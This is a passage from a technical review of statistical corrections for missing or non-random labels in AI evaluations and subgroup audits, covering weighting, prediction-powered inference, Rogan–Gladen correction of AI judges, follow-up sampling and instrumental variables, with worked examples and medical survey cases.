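| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 0.02 | 86% | 0.46 | 93% |

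Weighting alone did worse than no correction on both sets. The weights had to account for differences in the text of conversations, which are hard to model, and each weight was the ratio of two estimates. Guerdan and colleagues also divided the weighted total by the number of cases instead of the sum of the weights. That may explain the very large error on PRISM, since weights that are a third too small on average would turn a true score of 75 into 50. The last method is more stable because it estimates the whole weight in one step.

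Neither model helps if labels are missing not at random (MNAR). In the second version of the example, a model that perfectly matches the labelled cases predicts 5.3% harm for mild cases and 42.9% for severe ones. The doubly robust estimate is then 12.8%, the same as the weighted estimate. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) makes the general point that the observed data alone cannot provide a strongly robust estimate of the average for people who did not respond.

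### Why small groups suffer most

A few heavily weighted cases can dominate a score. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the first version of the example, 400 labels have weight 2 and 20 have weight 10, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 3,600 = 278. The 420 labels are roughly as informative as 278 equally weighted ones. The 95% interval for the harm rate runs from about 15% to 25%, and most of that uncertainty comes from the 20 severe cases.

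A group a tenth of this size would have about 40 labels for mild cases and 2 for severe ones. If 4 of the labelled mild cases are harmful, the weighted harm rate is 8%, 18% or 28%, depending on whether none, one or both of the labelled severe cases are harmful. There is also a 12% chance that reviewers label none of the group's 20 severe cases. The remaining labels then all have the same weight, so the effective sample size equals the number of labels, its maximum, even though the estimate is about 10%, half the true rate.

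Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar failure when they reweighted one AI system's past answers to estimate how well other systems would perform. They used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI models, and treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. After they stabilised the weights, the effective sample size was above 80% of the actual one, yet the method identified the better of two systems only 47% of the time, about the same as guessing. For the systems that differed meaningfully from the original, only 19% to 49% of the past answers resembled the new system's typical answers. The effective sample size measures only how evenly the weights are spread over the available cases, so it can't show which kinds of cases are absent.

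Small groups also give analysts a reason to estimate the chances of labelling from everyone's data, which can bias the small groups' scores. Suppose reviewers label 10% of severe cases in a large group but only 5% in a small one. A model that ignores group membership would give severe cases a weight of about 10 in both groups, although the correct weight in the small group is 20. With the harm rates used above, the small group's score would be about 16% instead of 20%.

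Analysts often trim large weights to make estimates more stable. Capping the weights in the first example at 5 raises the effective sample size from 278 to 386 but lowers the harm rate from 20% to 15.6%. Another common method caps weights at the 95th percentile. The severe cases are 20 of the 420 labels, just under 5%, so this would reduce all their weights to 2 and bring back the raw rate of 12.4%. If an auditor applies such a cap to several groups at once, it distorts the harm rate most for the group whose cases have the largest weights.

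Mild trimming can still be worthwhile. In the simulations in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, light trimming never made the estimates less efficient and consistently improved them when the model for the weights was right. Heavier trimming helped in many small samples but sometimes caused a bias that remained in large ones. Large weights can also be a sign that the model is wrong. In *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011) found that misspecified logistic regressions increased both bias and standard errors.

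### When the population changes too

To estimate how a model will perform in a hospital that has no labels yet, *Beyond the Training Distribution* multiplies two weights, one based on the chance of a label and one on how common each kind of patient is in the new hospital relative to the original data. If half of the new hospital's patients are severe cases, compared with a fifth in the example, each severe label gets a weight of 10 × 0.5/0.2 = 25 and each mild one 2 × 0.5/0.8 = 1.25. The estimated harm rate is 35%, which is correct if patients of the same severity have the same risk in both hospitals. But the effective sample size falls from 278 to 76.

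The paper tests a doubly robust version on American intensive-care records. The labels come from one hospital, and the targets are three others with a different mix of ages and ethnicities. In simulations with real patients but invented outcomes, older patients had a higher risk and were less likely to have a label. The doubly robust method had the least bias in all three target hospitals. Estimates could be badly wrong when a method corrected only for missing labels, only for the change of hospital, or for both by multiplying the two weights without a prediction model.

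With real laboratory results, the corrections sometimes made a large difference. For a blood test that detects strain on the heart, the corrected estimate of the model's error was much higher than the uncorrected one in two of the hospitals. The true error there is unknown because many patients never had the test. In another simulation, a hidden variable affected both the outcome and the chance of a label, and every method became more biased as the variable's influence grew. The paper suggests using the method for subgroups, where a doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient could be such a variable.

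### A test with every outcome known

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, could check weighted scores against the true score because they had the outcome for every case. A chain of thought is the reasoning that an AI model writes before its answer, and it is faithful if the answer depends on it. To test this, they gave models arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the final answer changed correctly. Some published analyses of reasoning include only problems that the model originally answered correctly, and Pan and Pan asked how much that restriction changes the score.

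Their largest test used 1,000 problems and the model GLM-5.3, which answered 51.5% of the original problems correctly. It passed the faithfulness test on 50.7% of all problems but on 58.1% of those it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. If the correctly answered problems are treated as the labelled cases, a problem on which the model passed the faithfulness test was 1.35 times as likely to be labelled as one on which it failed. Three other models also had positive gaps, from 1.6 to 6.0 points, though the two smallest could be due to chance.

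Problem difficulty is a plausible reason for the gap, because the model might both answer harder problems wrongly and fail the faithfulness test on them. Pan and Pan therefore weighted each correctly answered problem by its number of editable operations, a rough measure of difficulty.

| GLM-5.3 estimate | Faithfulness | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly answered problems only | 58.1% | |
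| Weighted with logistic regression | 56.4% | 23% |
| Weighted by exact number of operations | 55.5% | 34% |
| All problems | 50.7% | |

The logistic regression did worse partly because it fitted a smooth curve to accuracy. It predicted that the model would answer 68% of one-operation problems correctly, but the model answered 75% correctly. This underestimate gave too much weight to the problems with the highest faithfulness.

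Better modelling of the same covariate could not have removed the rest of the gap. Among problems with eight operations, for example, faithfulness was 50.0% for those answered correctly and 41.5% for all of them. Even in a controlled arithmetic test, the number of operations was not enough to make the missing outcomes MAR. The usual warning signs were absent, since the largest weight was only 3.8 and the effective sample size was 472 out of 515. Pan and Pan advise evaluators to score every problem when they can, and otherwise to state which problems the score describes.

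### Feedback with known probabilities

Evaluators can avoid estimating π by choosing it themselves. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies sites that rank AI models by showing people two answers and asking which is better. To save effort, a site may choose the next pair of models based on the results so far. This makes the sample uneven, but the site knows the probability with which it chose each pair and can weight the result accordingly.

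The simulation ran 10,000 comparisons among ten models, with another AI model playing the users. The site usually chose a pair from the five models then in the lead, but one time in ten it chose at random from all 45 possible pairs. A pair of leading models therefore had about a 9.2% chance of being next. Any other pair had about a 0.2% chance, so its weight was roughly 40 times as large.

The ranking method gives each model a single strength score. Real preferences don't fit such scores perfectly, so without weights the result depends on which pairs the site shows most. Sargent and colleagues calculated intervals that should have contained the true difference in strength between each pair of models 90% of the time. For the worst of the 45 pairs, the unweighted intervals contained it only 40% of the time, and the weighted ones 88%. When the site chose pairs almost evenly, both figures were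 88%.

Uneven sampling can also make it easier to identify the best model. In a separate simulation, a site that concentrated on models still in contention for first place confirmed the best one in 52% of runs, compared with 38% when it chose pairs evenly. But the site has to keep sampling the other pairs too. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of selection shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of how often one model beats the other can reach the usual precision, even with help from an imperfect AI judge. An auditor could apply the same approach to safety by reading more conversations from groups or topics where harm seems likely, as long as every kind of conversation keeps some chance of review.

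### Probabilities set and probabilities estimated

When an evaluator uses only recorded facts to set each case's probability of being labelled, labels are MAR by design, and the evaluator can ensure overlap by giving every case a nonzero probability. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes such a design, in which an AI judge rates every item and people rate a sample chosen with known probabilities. The weights can still be large, but the evaluator can prevent this by sampling small groups at higher rates.

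When other people's behaviour determines which cases are labelled, the probability of having a label must be estimated, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the records capture what influenced that behaviour. *Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression* follows children and adolescents with HIV in western Kenya, some of whom had no test result for the amount of virus in their blood. For the second round of tests, the researchers multiplied three estimated probabilities: having a result the first time, coming back, and having a result the second time. If these were 90%, 80% and 75% for a child, the product would be 54% and the weight would be 1/0.54, or about 1.85. The method assumes that the children's initial characteristics and earlier results explain who is missing. It would fail if children who had recently stopped taking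 their medicine were more likely to stay away than others with the same records.

Many evaluations of AI systems involve both kinds of probability. Sargent and colleagues assume that everyone who sees a pair of answers states a preference, but on a real site some people leave without voting. An auditor might invite a random tenth of a chatbot's users to answer a questionnaire. The auditor then knows each user's chance of being invited, but not their chance of replying. If users whom the chatbot harmed are less likely to reply, weighting by the chance of an invitation will not correct the resulting bias.

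## Filling gaps with model predictions and AI judges

An AI judge can rate every conversation, including those of users who ignored the questionnaire. Treating these ratings as correct would carry the judge's errors into every group's score, so auditors correct the ratings with a smaller set of human labels. The correction can use either the judge's average error or its sensitivity and specificity. The choice matters most when the human labels are not a random sample.

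### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which dates from 2023, corrects for the average error:

estimate = average prediction over all cases + average of (label − prediction) over labelled cases

Suppose a group has 1,000 conversations and the judge flags 240 of them as harmful. People label a random 100 and find 22 harmful, but the judge had flagged 27 of them. The judge overcounted by 5 percentage points on this sample, so the estimate for the group is 24% − 5% = 19%. This is lower than the 22% from the labels alone because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample (27%) than of the whole group (24%).

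Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, explain that the method is a special case of the doubly robust estimator in which every case has the same chance of a label. They stress that the estimate is valid however bad the predictions are, because poor predictions only make it less precise. A short derivation shows why, and also what the method needs. The true harm rate is the average prediction plus the average error over all cases, where the error is the label minus the prediction. The estimate uses the average error over labelled cases instead. Subtracting one from the other gives

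bias = average error on labelled cases − average error on all cases

The judge's accuracy does not appear in this formula. The bias is zero if labelled and unlabelled cases have the same average error, which random labelling ensures on average. If harm affects who gets a label, the two averages usually differ. Let p be the true harm rate and q the harmful share of the labelled cases, and suppose the judge is equally accurate on labelled and unlabelled cases. Then

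bias = (q − p) × (1 − J), where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The raw score's bias is q − p, so the predictions remove a share J of it. For example, suppose the true harm rate is 20%, harmful cases are half as likely as harmless ones to get a label, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The raw score is 11.1%, and the judge's verdicts raise it to 17.3%. Another group with a true rate of 18% and random labels would still appear to have a higher harm rate, although its true rate is lower.

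Song and colleagues tested what happens when labels are missing not at random (MNAR), using 46,418 locations with both actual house prices and predictions from satellite images. They hid most of the prices, but made prices above a cutoff 2, 5 or 10 times as likely as the others to stay visible. They estimated how prices relate to income, night-time light and road length, using either the visible prices alone or one of five prediction-based methods. All six approaches gave biased estimates, although some were close to the truth by chance. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

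Weighting can extend the method to labels missing at random (MAR) if the auditor knows or can estimate each case's chance of being labeled. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (Chen, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) compares nine prediction-based methods, including the one it proposes. Six assume that labels are missing completely at random, three assume that they are MAR, and none allows for labels missing not at random (MNAR).

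The predictions must also come from a model that has not learned from the labels used to correct them. When Song and colleagues used the same 1,000 prices to help train a model and then to correct its predictions, the model's errors looked smaller than they were. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the truth 90% of the time did so only about half the time. With separate training data, the intervals contained it close to 90% of the time. An auditor who rewrites an AI judge's instructions until it agrees with the human labels, and then uses those labels to measure its error, risks the same overconfidence.

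### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the other correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the recorded-rate formula, used earlier for clinical labels, for the true rate p. If the judge flags a share f of a group's cases, then

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example above, the judge flags 24% of all conversations, so the corrected rate is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 20%, which equals the true rate.

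In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply this correction to AI judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of cases that both people and the judge have labelled. They show that the uncorrected share is too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. For example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity overstates any rate below 75%, and flags 33% of conversations when 5% are harmful.

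Lee and colleagues also compare the corrections' assumptions about the calibration set. The next table applies their comparison to the same 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful. "By verdict" means the Begg–Greenes correction, with the judge's verdict in place of the test result.

| Estimated harm rate (true rate 20%) | Random tenth labelled | Quarter of harmful and half of harmless labelled | Half of flagged and a tenth of unflagged labelled |
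|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 20% | 11.1% | 42.9% |
| Prediction-powered | 20% | 17.3% | 5.6% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 20% | 20% | Below zero |
| By verdict | 20% | 14.1% | 20% |

All four methods work when reviewers choose the cases to label at random. When labelling depends only on whether a case is harmful, only Rogan–Gladen works, because the judge's measured sensitivity and specificity remain unbiased. When reviewers choose cases according to the judge's verdict, Rogan–Gladen fails badly and the estimate by verdict is correct. An auditor therefore needs to know how reviewers chose the cases before picking a correction.

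The middle column is an MNAR problem that the labels alone could not solve, because they gave only two numbers per group for three unknowns. Adding a judge's verdict on every case gives five numbers. If labelling depends only on the outcome, there are also five unknowns: the harm rate, the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the chances that a harmful and a harmless case get a label. The harm rate can then be identified if the judge is better than chance. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where half of the test cases were positive and the positive share of the calibration set ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen was unbiased throughout, while the other methods were biased whenever the calibration share differed from 50%.

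The simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, but with real labels they may differ, because the harms that get labelled are often easier to detect. If the judge catches 95% of the labelled harms but only 80% of all harms, the corrected rate in the example falls from 20% to 16.5%. If that happens in only one of two equally safe groups, the correction makes that group look safer than the other.

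### How good the judge has to be

Rogan–Gladen is less precise than prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two for labels missing completely at random and find that prediction-powered estimates vary less. They also examine a tuned version of prediction-powered inference:

estimate = average label + λ × (average prediction on unlabelled cases − average prediction on labelled cases)

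Setting λ = 0 uses only the labels, and setting λ = 1 gives the original method. The analyst picks the λ that minimizes the variance, so a weak judge gets little weight.

Suppose the auditor has 100 random labels and 1,000 unlabelled conversations, with the same judge and harm rate as before. The 95% interval around the harm rate is about ±8 percentage points using the labels alone, ±7 with prediction-powered inference and ±6 with the tuned version. With Rogan–Gladen it is about ±10, which is wider than if the auditor had ignored the judge.

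Lee and colleagues work out when Rogan–Gladen would beat labels alone if the judge could rate unlimited cases. Their condition implies that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when 50% of cases are harmful, about 93% when 10% are, and 99% when 1% are. They tested seven AI judges on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on a different benchmark. For rare harms, the main reason to use Rogan–Gladen is that the labeled cases aren't a random sample.

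### When the judge is worse for one group

A correction can also create a gap between groups if it uses the same error rates for both. Suppose two groups have the same true harm rate of 10%, and the judge's specificity is 95% in each. But the judge detects 90% of harmful conversations in the first group and 60% in the second, perhaps because the second group writes in a dialect it handles less well. Correcting both groups with the same error rates would then make the first group's harm rate look higher than the second's.

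| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 13.5% | 10.5% |
| Corrected with pooled sensitivity of 75% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 10% | 10% |

The raw verdicts show a false gap of 3 points, and the pooled Rogan–Gladen correction widens it to more than 4. The correction subtracts the same number from both flagged shares and then divides by J, which is 0.70 here, so it multiplies any gap caused by unequal errors by 1/0.70. Prediction-powered inference with a pooled average error would subtract 2 points from each group's flagged share, giving 11.5% and 8.5% and leaving the false gap at 3 points. With a separate average error for each group, it would also give 10% for both.

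Correcting each group separately removes the bias but needs many labels. A random 100 labels from group 2 would include only about 10 harmful conversations. If the judge caught 6 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 31% to 83%, and the corrected harm rate from 7% to 21%. Pooling the groups would narrow the interval for the harm rate but bias the estimate.

A group for which the judge is less accurate also needs more human labels to reach the same precision. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* provides a formula for the number, which simplifies to

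1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

Here N is the number of cases the judge rates, n is the number people also rate, and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings explain. The result, n*, is the number of human ratings that would give the same precision without a judge. If the judge rates 2,000 cases in each group, matching the precision of 200 human ratings alone takes about 44 human ratings in a group where R² is 0.8 and about 144 in a group where it is 0.3. If both groups had the same number of human ratings, the second group's score would be much less certain.

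There is little direct evidence on how much AI judges' errors differ between groups of people. In the Indian-language checks described earlier, people agreed with an AI judge less often in Punjabi than in Hindi. This suggests that error rates vary by language, but agreement rates don't distinguish missed harm from false alarms.

### Borrowed error rates

The same problem arises in comparisons between AI models when a judge's error rates are measured once and reused. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark the answers that two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

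| Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points (95% interval) | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate errors | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

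With shared error rates, the correction made a wrong estimate much worse, and the intervals did not reflect the error. Both judges marked Qwen 2.5 (J = 0.38 and 0.53) far more accurately than Gemma 3 (J = 0.09 and 0.18). Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but dividing by a J as small as 0.09 greatly magnifies small sampling errors, so the intervals became too wide to be useful. The tuned prediction-powered method got the direction of the difference right but overstated its size. When Fiedler doubled the number of human labels for this method, the estimates hardly changed and both intervals excluded the true value.

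Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference, before trusting a shared correction. Passing this check does not rule out a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. But the shared Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

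Even when J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is exactly equal across groups, correcting with pooled error rates can create a false gap. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in one group, and the reverse in another, so J is 0.70 in both. If 10% of conversations in each group are harmful, the judge flags 27% and 17%. Correcting both with the average sensitivity and specificity, which are each 85%, gives 17.1% and 2.9%, a gap of 14 points between two equally safe groups. An auditor should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately across groups. When harms are rare, a difference in specificity biases the comparison most, as with clinical labels.

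### When the judge flags nothing

The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot work for a judge that never flags a failure. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a deployed AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Using program-generated test conversations, they compared an automated check that passes or fails each conversation with a human review of the full transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers found 9 recurring problems and the check caught 2. In another, the check passed all 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

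If a check flags 0% of cases, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is specificity minus one, which is at most zero. The corrected harm rate is therefore zero or negative, whatever the true rate. If the check never flags anything, the denominator, J, is also zero, so the formula divides by zero. An auditor who used this check to compare two groups of customers would find a failure rate of 0% in both, and no reweighting of its verdicts could reveal a difference.

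The AI model behind the check flagged more possible problems than these results suggest. It noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check failed none of them because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. The scoring form was also too narrow. It had categories for understanding the customer's intent, matching the brand's voice and personalising the reply, so the model filed 113 of its 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The notes do vary between conversations, so an auditor could compare a sample of them with human labels and correct them.

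The check was worst at detecting problems that only show up across several turns, such as an item in the cart that the customer never ordered. Any judge with this weakness will have lower sensitivity for groups whose members tend to have longer conversations, for instance because they need to rephrase their requests. Measuring the judge's accuracy on short conversations would not reveal this gap.

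Human reviewers also miss defects. When two people independently reviewed 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements were cases where one had missed a real defect. Reviewers probably missed some defects in the main batches too, so the check's true sensitivity may be even lower than reported.

### Subgroup audits with few labels

Predictions are most useful when the labelled cases are few but randomly chosen. In *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, Gao and Gronsbell (2026) developed a method for comparing a classifier's accuracy between groups. The method is "semi-supervised" because it uses both a small labelled sample and many unlabelled cases. For each group, it fits a regression to the labelled cases that predicts the outcome from the classifier's score and other recorded facts. It then applies the regression to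 the unlabelled cases and calculates the accuracy measures from the predicted outcomes.

If the model's only input is the classifier's verdict, filling gaps with its predictions is again the Begg–Greenes correction. Adding the exact score, age or type of insurance can improve the predictions.

Gao and Gronsbell include the classifier's score and verdict in every regression. This makes the predicted and actual numbers of sick patients match in the labelled sample, both overall and among patients the classifier flags. The estimates are therefore right in large samples even if the regression has the wrong shape, as long as the labelled patients are chosen at random.

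Gao and Gronsbell applied the method to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge notes, comparing White and non-White patients. Only 872 patients had a label based on expert review, while 28,766 did not. The estimated gaps in sensitivity and in false positive rate had at least 43.5% less variance than estimates from the labels alone. None of the methods showed a clear difference between the groups. The analysis assumes that the 872 patients were a simple random sample. Gao and Gronsbell note that random sampling within each group would also work, but that the labels would need to be weighted if their availability depended on recorded facts.

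Greater precision can be misleading. An older semi-supervised method assumes that the classifier's scores follow a particular mathematical form. In a simulation that broke this assumption, the method substantially understated the gap in sensitivity between two groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap about 70% of the time with 400 labels but less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because more labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

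Using several classifiers at once can further reduce the number of labels needed. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) treat each case's true outcome as a hidden category and assume that the classifiers' scores are distributed differently in each category. Their method keeps the known outcomes of labelled cases and starts with a guess for each unlabelled case. It estimates the distribution of scores in each category, uses these distributions to update the guesses, and repeats these two steps 1,000 times. It then draws outcomes for the unlabelled cases many times, using the final probabilities of each outcome, and averages the resulting accuracy scores.

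In one test, the classifiers predicted critical outcomes for patients in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database. The researchers drew 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients from the same population 50 times. Each time, they compared the estimated accuracy for each demographic group with the accuracy measured on thousands of other labelled patients. The method reduced the average error of subgroup scores by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the 20 labels alone.

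Twenty labels are a very weak baseline, since a group with a fifth of the patients would have only about four of them. Across the study's main tasks, the method's advantage over labels alone shrank from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 1.6-fold with 100. The second-best method in the subgroup test reduced the error by factors of about 3.0, 2.4 and 2.2, so the improvement over it was small for race and age. Gao and Gronsbell found this older, second-best method to be overconfident, so a low average error in one data set does not guarantee that a method's assumptions will hold in another.

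Shanmugam and colleagues also assume, unlike Gao and Gronsbell, that a given set of scores implies the same risk in every group. Suppose patients with certain scores have a 20% risk in one group and a 40% risk in another of the same size. The method would assign a risk of about 30% to both, hiding the kind of difference a subgroup audit is meant to find. The results suggest that this error mattered less in the hospital data than the noise from having only 20 labels, but it could matter more as the number of labels grows.

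If labelling depended only on the outcome, the labelled cases would still show which scores are typical of sick and healthy patients, and the many unlabelled cases would largely determine the estimated share of each. The method might then work with some MNAR labels, for the same reason that Rogan–Gladen does. Shanmugam and colleagues tested only labels drawn at random from the same population as the unlabelled cases and left other kinds of labelling to future work.

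## Follow-up samples, outside information and bounds

The most reliable way to deal with labels that are missing not at random (MNAR) is to collect some of them. An auditor who can't do that needs outside information, and using each kind requires an assumption that the labels alone can't confirm. If none of those assumptions is credible, the auditor can still report the range of scores consistent with the data.

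### Following up a random sample

Suppose a group has 1,000 conversations, of which 200 are harmful. Users label 15% of the harmful ones and 30% of the rest, which makes 270 labels, 30 of them harmful. Coverage is 27% and the observed harm rate is 11.1%. The 730 unlabelled conversations contain the other 170 harmful ones. If reviewers read a random tenth of these, they can expect to find about 17 harmful conversations among 73, a rate of 23.3%. Weighting the two rates by the sizes of the two parts gives the true rate:

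0.27 × 11.1% + 0.73 × 23.3% = 20%

The calculation doesn't use the response ratio, so it works however strongly harm affects who gets a label. However, the estimate is less precise, with a 95% interval of about ±7 percentage points, mostly because 73 conversations represent 730.

*Double sampling for informatively missing data* (Levis, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) studies double sampling, in which researchers follow up a sample of the unlabelled cases. Its motivating example is a comparison of two weight-loss operations, where many patients leave their health plan before anyone records their later weight. Patients with poor results might stay because they need more care, or leave to look for it elsewhere, so even the direction of the bias is unclear. Like weighting, double sampling needs overlap and labels that are missing at random (MAR), but these conditions apply only to the follow-up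 of unlabelled cases, which the researchers largely control.

To compare groups, an auditor should sample each one separately and follow up the most cases where coverage is lowest. If 20% of the unlabelled cases are harmful, following up 100 cases leaves a group's score uncertain by about ±0.8 points at 90% coverage and ±3.1 points at 60%. The group with 60% coverage would need 16 times as many follow-ups to reach the same precision as the other.

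The new labels also have to measure the same thing as the old ones. If the old labels are users' votes and the new ones are reviewers' verdicts, strict reviewers will raise the score most in the group with the fewest votes. Having reviewers label some conversations that already have votes would show how far the two standards differ.

### When some of the sample does not answer

Reviewers can read a stored conversation without the user's help, but a questionnaire works only if the user answers it. Levis and colleagues draw the same distinction between reading patients' charts and phoning them. Suppose the auditor in the example sends a questionnaire to a random fifth of the 730 silent users. The chatbot harmed 34 of these 146 people. If half of those 34 and three quarters of the others reply, the auditor sees 17 harmful cases among 101 replies, or 16.8%. The group's score is then 15.3%, which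 is closer to the true rate than 11.1% but still too low.

Because 45 people don't reply, the group's harm rate could be anywhere from 11.5%, if the chatbot harmed none of them, to 34%, if it harmed all of them. Without any follow-up, the range would have been 3% to 76%. The width of the new range is the unlabelled share of the group (73%) times the non-response rate in the follow-up (31%), or about 22 points. Persuading some of the 45 to reply would narrow the range, but contacting more people wouldn't.

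HIV clinics have used follow-up samples to find out what happened to patients who stopped coming. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* covers clinics in Zambia that had lost touch with 17% of their patients. Staff tried to trace 2,892 of the 28,111 lost patients and learned whether the patient was alive in 75% of cases. About 17% of the lost patients had died. Adding this information raised the estimate of two-year mortality among all patients from 1.9% to 7.0%. Because the outcomes of the other 25% are unknown, the share of lost patients who had died could be anywhere from 13% to 38%, ignoring the survey's weights. Tracing succeeded for 54% of patients at one site and 93% at another, so a comparison between clinics would be less reliable than the overall figure.

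People who can't be traced may be the worst off. In *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, 68 of 410 patients on HIV treatment had dropped out of contact. Tracing showed that 40 had died, but 22 remained missing. Before treatment, the missing patients had much weaker immune systems than those still in care, with a median of 37 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre of blood compared with 98. Tracing raised known deaths from 7% to 17% of all patients. If all the missing patients had died too, the figure would be 22%.

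The method of follow-up can also affect which patients are found. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* compares two ways of finding young patients who had left HIV care in southern Africa. Their death rate was slightly higher than that of patients who had stayed in care where researchers traced them (13.4% compared with 12.6%), but lower where researchers looked for them in linked health records. One possible reason is that a patient who appears in another clinic's records is probably alive and getting treatment. But the two methods were used in different places, which may explain some of the difference.

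### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes who gets a label but is unrelated to the outcome. A company can create one by randomly assigning how it asks for feedback, for example with a small rating button in 1,000 conversations and a pop-up in another 1,000.

| Request | Labels | Harmful labels | Observed harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small button | 180 | 20 | 11.1% |
| Pop-up | 590 | 110 | 18.6% |

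Randomisation makes the true harm rate about the same in both halves. The observed rates differ, so the labels can't be missing completely at random. If the difference persists among users with the same recorded characteristics, the labels are missing not at random (MNAR).

The instrument doesn't reveal the harm rate by itself. In the pop-up half, 110 conversations are known to be harmful and 410 have no label, so the rate could be anywhere from 11% to 52%. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, get a single figure by adding an assumption about how the instrument works:

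chance of no label = (effect of the request) × (effect of the user's hidden traits)

Under this assumption, the pop-up cuts every user's chance of staying silent by the same proportion, so the users it persuades resemble those who remain silent. The pop-up produced 410 extra labels, of which 90 (22%) were harmful. Applying the same rate to the 410 users who remained silent adds another 90 harmful conversations, for a total of 200 in 1,000, which matches the true rate of 20% used to construct the example.

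The assumption fails if the pop-up works better on satisfied users. In the example, it halved the chance of silence for everyone, from 90% to 45% among harmed users and from 80% to 40% among the rest. If it had lowered harmed users' chance of silence only to 72%, there would have been 56 harmful labels among 536, and the method would have estimated a harm rate of 10.3%. The instrument also fails if the pop-up irritates people into voting down good answers, or if the company shows it mostly after long conversations. And if one group ignores pop-ups, there will be too few extra labels in that group to estimate anything.

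Zhang and colleagues applied their method to an HIV survey in Botswana, where 19% of 4,997 adults had no test result. They used the interviewers' age, sex and experience as instruments, because interviewers were assigned at random and some were better at persuading people to take the test. HIV prevalence was 21.4% among adults with results and an estimated 38.4% among the others, or 24.7% overall. The interval for the overall figure, 18.6% to 30.8%, is surprisingly wide given that only a fifth of the results are missing, and it includes the uncorrected rate of 21.4%. *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable* (2016) analyses the same survey with a different assumption about how people respond, and Zhang and colleagues cite its estimate as 25.8%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates would be wrong if the interviewers' characteristics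 were poor instruments.

The best-known method of this kind is the selection model James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It has one equation for whether a person responds and another for the outcome, and the instrument appears only in the first. Hidden influences on response and outcome are correlated, and are usually assumed to follow a joint normal distribution. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) used such models to estimate HIV prevalence in rural South Africa, where only 45% of women and 33% of men had agreed to a test. The instruments were the interviewer and a food voucher that some households received late in the survey. The models in this table allow forms of correlation other than the normal one.

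| Estimated HIV prevalence (95% interval) | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Tested people only | 27% (26–28) | 16% (14–17) |
| Imputation, assuming MAR | 28% (28–29) | 17% (17–18) |
| Selection model, interviewer | 37% (33–41) | 21% (16–25) |
| Selection model, voucher | 39% (31–47) | 33% (19–46) |
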